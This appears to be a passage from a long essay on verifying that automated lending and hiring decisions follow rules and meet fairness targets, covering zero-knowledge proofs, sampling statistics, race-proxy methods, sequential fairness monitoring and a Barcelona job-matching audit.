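An organization can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that its decisions followed the rules without publishing its model or appointing a committee. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true. Balan and colleagues list three requirements: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one, and the exchange reveals nothing beyond the statement's truth. Many practical systems weaken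 the second requirement slightly, so that cheating is possible in theory but would take an unrealistic amount of computing power.

To build such a proof, software first rewrites the decision as a series of additions and multiplications. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the result as

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *x* is the public input, *w* is what the prover keeps secret and *y* is the public result. For the lender's income condition, *x* could be a commitment to the applicant's record, *w* the income and repayments in that record, and *y* the decision.

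The condition is that repayments *R* are less than 30% of income *I*. If both are whole numbers, this is the same as

3*I* − 10*R* − 1 ≥ 0.

With an income of 3,000 and repayments of 840, the left side is 599. The lender proves that this number fits in 20 binary digits, without revealing the digits. With repayments of 930, the left side is −301. The proof system works with remainders after division by a very large prime, so −301 becomes that prime minus 301, which is far too large for 20 binary digits. The lender therefore cannot produce a valid proof that this applicant met the condition.

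*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes how a protocol based on Kroll's work combines these tools:

1. An authority commits to a private value *y*, such as a secret cut-off.
2. It commits to a person's details *x* and to the result *z*, and proves that *f*(*x*, *y*) = *z* for the announced procedure *f*.
3. It posts the proof in a public log that nobody can overwrite. Anyone can check that *y* is the value it committed to at the start.
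4. A person who disputes the result files a claim containing *x*, *z*, the random number behind the commitment to *x* and a message that the authority signed earlier.

A public judging procedure then checks the signatures on both sides. According to the same paper, Kroll's preliminary analysis of the protocol was informal and considered only whether the authority could be held to account. But in a dispute, the applicant might be the one lying.

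### How much the proofs cost

Scaramuzza and colleagues built a system for a scenario in which a financial institution must show an auditor that its credit scores came from an approved model while keeping the model confidential. The institution commits to the model and to a set of approved inputs. It then gives the auditor a proof that the committed model produced a given score from one of those inputs.

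The proof times come from an Apple desktop-class machine. The logistic regression predicted income from census records, the credit network used a public German credit dataset, and the image network was included to test larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (ezkl software) | 110 | 607 ms | 155 ms | 33.2 KB |
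| Logistic regression (snarkjs software) | 110 | 409 ms | 326 ms | 20.7 KB |
| Credit-risk network (ezkl) | 7,800 | 739 ms | 151 ms | 20.8 KB |
| Largest image network (ezkl) | 3.5 million | 7,803 ms | not reported | not reported |

At the credit network's proving speed, the lender could prove a year's 20,000 decisions in about four hours, not counting set-up and other overhead. The auditor could verify them in 50 minutes, and the proofs would take up about 416 MB. This is practical, although proving a decision takes about 100,000 times as long as running the network without a proof, which takes 6.7 millionths of a second per applicant.

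In the image tests, proving took almost the same time for a network of 415,000 parameters as for one of 3.5 million, because the software padded all the networks to the same size. The results are therefore a limited guide to how long proving would take for larger models.

An organisation with far more decisions could choose to prove only a sample. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that the average proving time for the credit network fell to 71 ms per decision when they proved 10% of decisions, and to 8 ms when they proved 1%. A hash chain made later changes to the rest detectable, much as the lender's daily hashes do. But sampling gives only a statistical guarantee. For the lender, 1% means 200 proofs, and 200 clean decisions would show only that the violation rate is probably below 1.5%. The auditor must also choose the sample after the lender has committed to all its decisions. Otherwise,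 the lender could follow the rules only for the decisions it knows will be checked.

Special processors can run a model in a sealed area and certify which program ran. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite studies in which this took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as an ordinary run. The auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and a flaw in the processor can make the certification unreliable.

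The proofs also apply to a slightly altered model, because proof systems use whole-number arithmetic and the software has to round the network's values. With current tools, rounding can introduce relative errors of up to one part in a thousand. If a lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is above 90%, an applicant who scores 90.05% in the original model could score 89.96% in the rounded one, and the proof would support a refusal. The lender can avoid this conflict by using the rounded model for real decisions too.

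A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the proof method used for the credit network, which is a problem when evidence must be kept for a long time. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for an audit whose evidence matters for five to ten years. Other methods should resist quantum computers, but their proofs are larger and slower to verify.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that the lender computed a decision correctly does not show that the applicant earns 3,000 a month. The lender may have misread a payslip, or the applicant may have forged it. A digital signature from the employer would show who issued the payslip and that nobody had altered it since, but the employer could still have signed a false figure.

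The gap between the payslip and the model is also hard to close with cryptography. Balan and colleagues divide an AI system's life cycle into stages, from collecting raw data through training to everyday use, and argue that each stage should be provably linked to the one before. In 2025, they knew of no system that linked all the stages this way. Most of the work they reviewed covered isolated stages, such as training or the calculation of a single output.

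A proof also does not show whether the rule is sound. Even if the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had proved that it applied its cut-off correctly to every patient, the racial gap in health would have remained.

An auditor can also verify some conditions beyond consistent application of the rules. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that receives each applicant's gender for statistical purposes but must not use it in screening. The developer can prove that changing this input never changes the result. This proof would not show whether other inputs act as proxies for gender.

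The published rule may also have played little part in who got a loan. Branch staff might discourage some people from applying, so they never appear in the log. A manager might send favoured customers to another product with easier terms. In both cases, every recorded decision could still be correct. Even within the system, the proofs of Scaramuzza and colleagues apply to the committed model, which may not be the one in daily use. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that certification schemes more generally can fail when their assumptions do not hold.

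### Vague rules

Many rules are harder to check than the lender's, which needs only two amounts and a date. People who prefer rules to outcome targets often say that rules are easier to check, and the lender's rule supports that claim.

Suppose a recruiter must interview every applicant with "at least three years of relevant experience" for a job supervising a warehouse. One applicant has spent four years organising volunteers at a food bank. One reviewer counts that as relevant and another doesn't, and neither has misread the file. If a tenth of files are like this, a sample of 299 will contain about 30 of them. The measured violation rate could be anywhere between 0% and 10%, depending on the reviewer, and a larger sample won't narrow that range.

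The auditor can at least measure the disagreement. Suppose two reviewers each mark 80% of applicants as having relevant experience, and they agree on 85% of files. If they marked files independently, they would still agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. With agreement that weak, a single reviewer's count of violations is not very reliable.

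The recruiter could replace "relevant" with a list of job titles. A computer could then check every decision, but the list would be a proxy for the original requirement. The food bank organiser would probably fail because their title would not be on the list, and a perfect result would show only that the recruiter had followed the list. Kroll and colleagues note that laws and public policies are often deliberately imprecise. They accept that people can dispute whether a program's properties satisfy a policy even when those properties have been proved.

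Some official rules translate well into code. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a report for the Computing Research Association, mention a company that encoded parts of California's permitting regulations to automate permits for home solar panels. They consider zero-knowledge proofs well suited to sanctions screening, eligibility requirements and reporting thresholds, and less suited to rules that need substantial legal interpretation or discretion.

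A single regulation can contain both kinds. In their example of anti-money-laundering checks, a bank must screen every transaction against sanctions lists, may use simpler procedures for low-risk customers below a threshold, and must investigate further when a transaction involves a high-risk country. A computer can check the list and the threshold, but it can check the "low-risk" condition only after somebody has defined "low-risk".

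Legal texts can also contain mistakes that no coder can resolve. Chaudhri and colleagues cite a provision that Utah's Supreme Court found "entirely inoperable" in 1995 because its commands contradicted each other. Chaudhri and colleagues recommend that agencies publish machine-readable versions of important regulations alongside the ordinary text, which would remain authoritative. An auditor working from the machine-readable version would still need a lawyer to confirm that it matches the ordinary text.

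### Discretion without a record

At the hospital that used the care algorithm, an auditor could recompute the scores and confirm that each doctor received the right prompts to consider patients for extra help. But it would be hard to call any decision a doctor then made a violation, because the instruction was only to "consider" the patient.

Lending rules often leave similar room for judgment. Suppose the lender lets managers approve loans above the 30% limit "in exceptional circumstances", and they do so 400 times a year. A random sample of 299 would contain about six of these loans, and all of them would count as mismatches. If the managers recorded no reasons, the auditor could not tell a sound exception from a favour to a friend.

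A better log would show who made the exception, when, for what reason and on what evidence. The auditor could then confirm that the manager had the authority and that the documents support the reason. The auditor still could not recompute the judgement, because two careful managers might decide the same case differently. The auditor also needs records of refusals where a manager could have made an exception but did not, since favouritism may show up only when similar cases are compared.

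### Rules that exist only as a model or a prompt

An auditor with the stored model can perfectly check a rule such as "approve when the model's predicted chance of repayment exceeds 90%". For the 30% condition, an independent program exposed the rounding error, but nobody can write a separate version of a learned model's rule to compare it with, because the trained numbers are the rule. An odd decision therefore still complies if the model produced it. The auditor can confirm that the lender used its model consistently, but needs other evidence that the model does what the lender intended.

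Rule compliance is harder to check when a language model makes the decisions. A recruiter might give the model each CV with a prompt to "advance candidates with relevant experience and good communication skills". The rule is then an ordinary English sentence, and who advances depends on how the model interprets it.

Reproducing a decision can be difficult because language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same CV can get different answers. If a model would advance a certain candidate 90% of the time, two independent runs would disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, even if nothing in the system had changed. To make replay possible, the recruiter has to log the full prompt, the model version, the settings and any random seed, which is the number that determines the random choices. The recruiter may be unable to do this if the model runs on another company's computers.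 Balan and colleagues note that customers of such services cannot verify which version of a model they are getting.

Proofs also take far longer for language models than for credit models. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system called Priveri, which took 22.1 seconds to produce one token, or fragment of a word, with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that is small and old by 2026 standards. At that rate, a 200-token assessment of one candidate would take about 74 minutes. Priveri also offers only a probabilistic check, based on hidden test inputs placed at random among the real ones.

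Even a perfect replay would show only that this model, given this prompt and this CV, recommended an interview. Somebody still has to read the CV to judge whether the candidate has relevant experience, and another reader may disagree.

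## What population statistics does an outcome target need?

An outcome target for selection rates needs only counts, such as how many men and women the recruiter advanced. Two reviewers can still agree on these counts when they disagree about which candidates have relevant experience. But someone has to decide who belongs in the count and which group each person is in, and then work out how much of the result could be due to chance.

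### Who belongs in the count

A selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number in the eligible pool, meaning everyone who could have been selected. The hypothetical lender's pool includes 4,000 applications from group B. Suppose 400 of those applicants withdrew before the lender decided, and the lender logged them as refusals. An auditor who excludes those 400 gets an approval rate of 1,720 ÷ 3,600, or 48%, instead of 43%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Whoever sets the target therefore has to define "applicant" before anyone sees the figures.

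A selection rate also leaves out people who never enter the pool. An auditor has to compare the pool with an outside benchmark, such as a labour-force survey, to find out whether a group is missing.

The auditor must also choose whether to count people or applications, because someone who applies five times appears five times in a rate per application. Finally, the auditor must choose subgroups. A figure for all women can hide a problem that affects only older women, but every further split leaves fewer people in each group.

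### How precise is the lender's ratio?

If the target concerns only last year's decisions, the lender's impact ratio (0.827 to three decimal places) is exact and needs no confidence interval. The lender met the four-fifths benchmark.

A regulator may instead want to know about the underlying rates, meaning the chances of approval that applicants like these face in each group. The year's results are then only an estimate, because a different year's applicants would have produced slightly different counts. The usual interval works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

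√[(1 − *p*ₐ)/*a* + (1 − *p*ᵦ)/*b*],

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the two approval rates and *a* and *b* are the numbers of approvals. For the lender this is √(0.48/8,320 + 0.57/1,720), or 0.0197. The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × 0.0197) to the ratio multiplied by it. That factor is 1.039, so the interval is 0.796 to 0.860.

| Decisions used | Applications from group B | 95% interval for the ratio |
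|---|---|---|
| Full year | 4,000 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| One quarter | 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| One month | about 333 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
| A subgroup of B, compared with all of A for the year | 100 | 0.66 to 1.04 |

A year of decisions is not quite enough to show that the underlying ratio is above 0.8. If the rates stayed the same, the lender would need about 27,300 applications, or 16 months' worth, for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.8. More applications from group A would barely narrow the interval, since group B contributes 85% of the variance.

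The existence of a gap is much easier to establish. The standard test divides the difference between the two rates by

√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*ₐ + 1/*n*ᵦ)],

where *p* is the approval rate for both groups together and *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of applicants. A result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The lender's is 10.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the nine-point gap. A report that calls a ratio "statistically significant" usually means only that the two rates differ. It doesn't mean that the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

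### How many people does an audit need?

An auditor can work out in advance how many people it takes to detect a gap of a given size. For 5% significance and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gap of that size four times out of five, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If a recruiter selects 20% of one group and 16% of the other, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.2944 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,440 people per group.

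The impact ratio in that example is exactly 0.8, but the sample size needed varies widely among pairs of rates with that ratio. Testing rates of 50% and 40% takes about 385 people per group, while testing rates of 5% and 4% takes about 6,700. The benchmark is therefore hardest to test for the most competitive jobs.

In general, more precise estimates need larger samples. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) puts the sample for direct estimation on the order of 1/ε² people from each group, where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error takes four times as many people, and an audit of ten groups needs a sample that large from each.

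### A hiring tool that passed in total

Combining data from many jobs gives larger samples but can conceal the gaps an auditor is looking for. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and two other universities, analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model trained on data from some of the employer's current staff then scored the applicants and recommended those above 0.5. The data agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research.

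Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the benchmark.

The researchers then examined each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact.

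Some of these could be false alarms. If the groups had equal underlying rates everywhere, 772 independent comparisons at the 5% level would still produce about 39 significant differences, though not all of them would disadvantage Black applicants or fall below 0.8. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the *m* tests from strongest evidence to weakest and compares the *k*th p-value with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 47 of 883 (5.3%) still showed it on Asian applicants.

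Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in each position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The 25.9% is a share of applications, although *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes it as a share of Black applicants. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one affected position.

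Dunham quotes Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, on how the totals can mislead. A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

The job-by-job method also misses some gaps. If an employer selects 180 of 300 White applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.72, but the test result is 1.77, so the position doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total because many applicants did not report their race. They also had no data on how well applicants would have done the job or whom the employers eventually hired. Their results show unequal screening at one company, which does not by itself make any employer's conduct illegal.

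They also found that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation at all, a pattern that cannot be detected from impact ratios. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would have been rejected from all four. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, the share rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. To measure this kind of exclusion, an auditor has to follow the same person across employers, which is impossible with only one employer's records or an annual table of selection rates.

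### When group labels are missing

Race was missing for 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data. Lenders often have even less data on race. US law generally bars creditors from collecting an applicant's race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where they must collect it (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*).

An auditor who drops people without a group label assumes that they resemble everyone else. Suppose the lender has no label for 10% of each group, a total of 2,000 people, of whom it approved 1,004. If all the approved people without labels belonged to group A and all the refused ones to group B, group B's approval rate would be 0.61 times group A's. In the opposite case, it would be 1.14 times group A's. Both extremes are unlikely, but the auditor cannot rule them out from the counts alone, and the range between them is about eight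 times as wide as the year's confidence interval. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) develops this approach for audits that have only proxies for group membership. As Xin and colleagues summarise its result, such data generally identify a range of possible disparities rather than a single figure.

The common alternative is to infer race from names and addresses. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then updates it using the places where each group lives. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.3% of everyone in group B but only 0.1% of everyone in group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is

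(0.4 × 0.003) ÷ (0.4 × 0.003 + 0.6 × 0.001) = 0.67.

If the auditor then assigns each applicant to the likelier group, labelling errors distort the ratio. Suppose the method correctly labels 90% of group A and 80% of group B, so 88% of all labels are right. The people labelled "B" consist of 3,200 members of group B and 1,600 members of group A. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured approval rates are 46.0% for group B and 51.5% for group A, and the ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.89. A lender with a true ratio of 0.79 would appear to pass at 0.87.

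Xin and colleagues prove the general version of this result for regression. Each inferred group's estimate is a weighted mixture of the true groups' effects, so the estimates tend to shift towards the majority group's effect even when most labels are right.

But the errors usually are related to approval, because address reflects wealth as well as race. Suppose the members of group B who are mislabelled "A" live in richer areas and have an approval rate of 60%, while the members of group A mislabelled "B" live in poorer areas and have a rate of 35%. The accuracy is still 88%, but the measured ratio is now 0.69. Xin and colleagues likewise found, using North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance prices, that inferring race could shrink or exaggerate the measured gap.

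Some auditors avoid assigning people to one group and use the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant above counts as 0.67 of a person in group B. This does not remove the bias. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have surnames whose bearers are 80% group B, and the other half have surnames whose bearers are 10% group B. If the lender approves 52% of group A and 43% of group B, the approval rates for the two halves are 44.8% and 51.1%. Weighting then gives estimates of 50.0% for group A and 45.5% for group B, a gap of 4.5 percentage points, which is half the true gap of 9.

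Regression can recover the full gap. Approval falls by 6.3 points as the share of group B rises by 70 points, so extending the line to shares of 0% and 100% gives approval rates of 52% and 43%. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) prove that this works if the race probabilities are accurate and if names and addresses don't help predict approval once race is known. Addresses often break the second condition, so the paper uses surnames alone, with starting race probabilities that vary by income. In a test built on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the Black–White ratio was 10.6 percentage points with weighting and 2.2 with regression. All three authors work for Stratyfy, a private company.

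*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) takes a related approach that keeps addresses. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. On North Carolina voter records, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. Most lenders cannot check either assumption with their own data, because that data does not include applicants' race.

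A confidence interval reveals little about these problems, so a lender could report a narrow interval around the wrong ratio. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty in the BISG probabilities added very little to the standard error, and concluded that the main error is probably bias.

### Checking every week

The standard 5% test is designed for a single look at the data, but outcome monitoring involves many. If the lender tested each week's decisions separately and the groups had equal underlying rates, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the lender instead ran each weekly test on all the data collected so far, the chance would fall to about 32% because the tests overlap, but it would keep rising for as long as the testing continued.

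One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% among 52 tests raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.3, so real gaps take longer to find. The auditor also has to fix the number of tests in advance.

Sequential tests remove that requirement. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) builds one from imaginary bets. In a simple version, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and compares one applicant from each group at a time. For each pair, the auditor bets 18% of the current money that the lender will approve the applicant from group A and refuse the one from group B. The money grows by 18% if that happens, shrinks by 18% if the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same.

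If both groups have the same approval rate, the bet is fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair, raise an alarm when it reaches 20 times the starting amount, and keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less however long the monitoring lasts.

At the lender's rates of 52% and 43%, the auditor wins 29.6% of the bets and loses 20.6%. The auditor's money would reach 20 after about 370 pairs on average, or roughly five weeks of applications from group B. In practice it would take longer, because the auditor would have to learn a good stake from the data. The same method can test the benchmark itself if each bet depends on 0.8 times group A's result minus group B's.

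A lender with 50 branches could run a separate test at each one and average the money across tests. The average of several fair bets is still fair, so the alarm level remains 20, but if only one branch is unfair, its test might have to reach 1,000 on its own to trigger the alarm. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers lacked explicit bounds on the average time such a combined test takes to raise an alarm.

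### Monitors that run alongside the system

A runtime monitor updates its estimate after every decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that produce an interval for a fairness measure, such as the gap in a bank's lending rates. Each update took less than a millisecond.

An interval can have one of two kinds of guarantee. A "pointwise sound" interval has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment chosen in advance. A "uniformly sound" interval has a 95% chance of containing it at all moments together, including future ones, so it must be wider. A manager who watches the display all year and acts the first time the interval crosses a limit needs the uniform kind.

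Other tools leave this protection to the user. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that raises an alarm when the gap between groups exceeds a set limit, either over the whole history or over a sliding window. The alarms in its examples compare the estimate with the limit without allowing for chance. If the lender set such an alarm at 0.8 with a monthly window, it would go off in almost a third of months even if the underlying ratio stayed at 0.83. The program can pull estimates from small samples towards an expected value, which reduces false alarms but also makes real changes look smaller.

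The display can still show patterns that a yearly total would hide. Baumeister and colleagues applied the program to the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025. Automated systems handled more than 90% of cases in Italian and English throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitoring from enforcement, in which software intervenes to keep a measure within a target range. Enforcement would change the lender's decisions on some applicants because of the running total, which would break its decision rule.

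### How much do the newer methods save?

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, also tried to reduce the number of times an outside auditor must query a model. They tested models that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The auditor had to decide whether the gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points. After each query, the method compared the best explanation with a larger gap to the best one with a smaller gap, and it stopped when one fitted the data sufficiently better. The table gives averages over 20 runs for their better-trained models on the Adult and American Community Survey (ACS) datasets.

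| What the auditor compared | True gap | Sequential: mean queries | Sequential: correct | Fixed sample: queries | Fixed sample: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% |
| Selection rates, ACS | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 4,000 | 100% |
| Selection rates among actual high earners, ACS | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 4,000 | 95% |
| Selection rates among actual high earners, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 3,362 | 100% |

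The savings were large only when the gap was far from the limit. In the last row, 80% of runs ended without a verdict. Most failures were of this kind, although one model that met the limit was wrongly rejected in 10% of runs. The comparison overstates the sequential method's advantage in the first row, since a much smaller fixed sample would have found a 17-point gap. In the last row, the fixed sample looks better than it should because it was the entire pool used to define the right answer. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error guarantees for their stopping limits.

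More access to the model can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For the ACS selection rates, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708 when the auditor could see the model's raw scores before their conversion to probabilities. But that test compares average scores, so it is only a proxy for a test of the decisions.

An active audit needs fewer queries because it chooses the most informative cases. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested this on a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased. The active methods needed 144 to 256 queries on average to reduce the error to 0.02, and the best of them was about 41 times faster than sampling a fixed share from each group. The speedup might be smaller for a less biased model.

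These methods suit an outsider who pays for each query. They help much less with the lender's annual target, because the lender already has all its decisions and cannot create more applicants from group B. The lender is limited mainly by the size of the group and the quality of the labels.

### The Barcelona Activa audit

One audit of a working service ran into nearly all of these difficulties. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. She founded Eticas, the auditing firm whose method she used, and the paper recommends the kind of continuous evaluation that such firms can provide. The work was part of an EU-funded research project.

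The service has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns a filtered list of candidates.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

Nobody logs the search terms or the filters, which can include sex and age. The agency does not know how TalentClue ranks candidates or whom the platform left out, and analysts do not record why they reject candidates. The auditor therefore could not have checked rule compliance at most stages, but could still count who reached the shortlist.

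In total, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the agency does not systematically collect results from employers, so the hiring figures may be incomplete.

The shortlists looked less equal when Galdón-Clavell divided them by type of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
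|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio for women was 0.77. The average minimum salary was also €1,147 lower for vacancies matched to women than for those matched to men, and it was lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

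The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates for mid-salary jobs is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but this does not show that the ratio of the rates is below 0.8. The estimated ratio is 0.786, and an auditor would need about 280,000 entries for each sex, more than the whole dataset contains, to show that the true ratio is below 0.8. The same candidate can also appear in many entries, so treating entries as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The firmer conclusion is that women were shortlisted less often for better-paid and full-time jobs. The audit had no data on qualifications or experience, so it could not test whether these explain the difference.

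The figure for non-binary candidates depends on far fewer records but is much further from the benchmark. Ten of 285 records (3.51%) were shortlisted, compared with 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. If the records are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.54, so even its upper end is well below 0.8. Galdón-Clavell nevertheless calls the finding indicative because the group is so small. She also reports that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers. That is weak evidence of a disparity, because the forwarding rate could still be as high as about 1% under the 3/*n* bound, and the rate for Spanish candidates was only 0.518%.

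Gender was missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports more than 240,000 records each for men and women, but only about 378,000 of the 497,000 records would remain after removing the 24% with no gender. It also reports a forwarding rate of 0.077% for a non-EU group of 242, which would be about 0.2 people.

The dataset contained no candidates aged 55 and over, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to register them, analysts or employers may have screened them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The auditor found the gap only by comparing the dataset with official statistics, because a selection rate cannot be calculated for a group with no applicants.

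The shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would by itself reduce the gap to 3.25 points and leave the impact ratio unchanged. The gap narrowed by more than that, so the ratio did improve, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87 if the two groups were about equal in size. These figures alone cannot show whether the agency's actions caused the improvement.

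## What should the observed outcomes be compared with?

An auditor can't tell from the narrowing gap at Barcelona Activa whether the system narrowed it, because the gap might have narrowed just as much if the agency had matched candidates another way. The same is true of the lender's nine-point approval gap, since applicants' incomes differ between the groups and some gap might exist whoever made the decisions. To find the system's effect, an auditor has to estimate a counterfactual baseline, which is the gap that would have existed if the decisions had been made another way.

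### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define an effect by giving each person two "potential outcomes". *Y*(1) is what happens to the person if the organisation uses the system, and *Y*(0) is what happens if it uses the alternative. The system's effect on that person is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

Nobody can observe both outcomes, since each person lives through only one. If an applicant is over-indebted five years after the system refused them a loan, the auditor knows *Y*(1) but not whether they would have been over-indebted anyway.

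The same applies to groups. Let *G*(1) be group A's average outcome minus group B's with the system, and *G*(0) the same gap under the alternative. The system's effect on the gap is

*G*(1) − *G*(0).

For the lender's approvals, *G*(1) is 9 points. If *G*(0) is 11, the system narrowed the gap by 2 points. If *G*(0) is 7, the system widened the gap by 2.

If the lender previously used a written rule, the auditor can easily find *G*(0) by applying that rule to this year's applications and counting the approvals. If loan officers used to decide, the auditor could ask them to judge the same applications without seeing the system's answers, although they may be less careful when no money is at stake. Neither method can recover a downstream outcome such as debt, because nobody can observe the debts a refused applicant would have had with the loan.

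### Four baselines

The alternative also has to be specified, and there are at least four candidates. The table shows them for the lender, with invented figures for the alternatives.

| Baseline | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | The lender's 9-point gap looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier human procedure, using last year's figures | 50% | 39% | 11 points | Progress |
| No system, so no loans | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Failure |
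| Best feasible alternative, a rule that also counts rent payments | 52% | 46% | 6 points | Failure |
| Ideal distribution, here equal approval rates | 50% | 50% | 0 points | Failure |

The second row shows the danger of looking only at the gap. Without any lending the gap disappears, but so do 10,040 loans.

Real decisions about pretrial detention show the same reversal. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm improved on judges' decisions. It could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Narayanan also cites Stevenson and Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool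 can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, an algorithm that jails fewer people than judges do can still be worse than jailing nobody.

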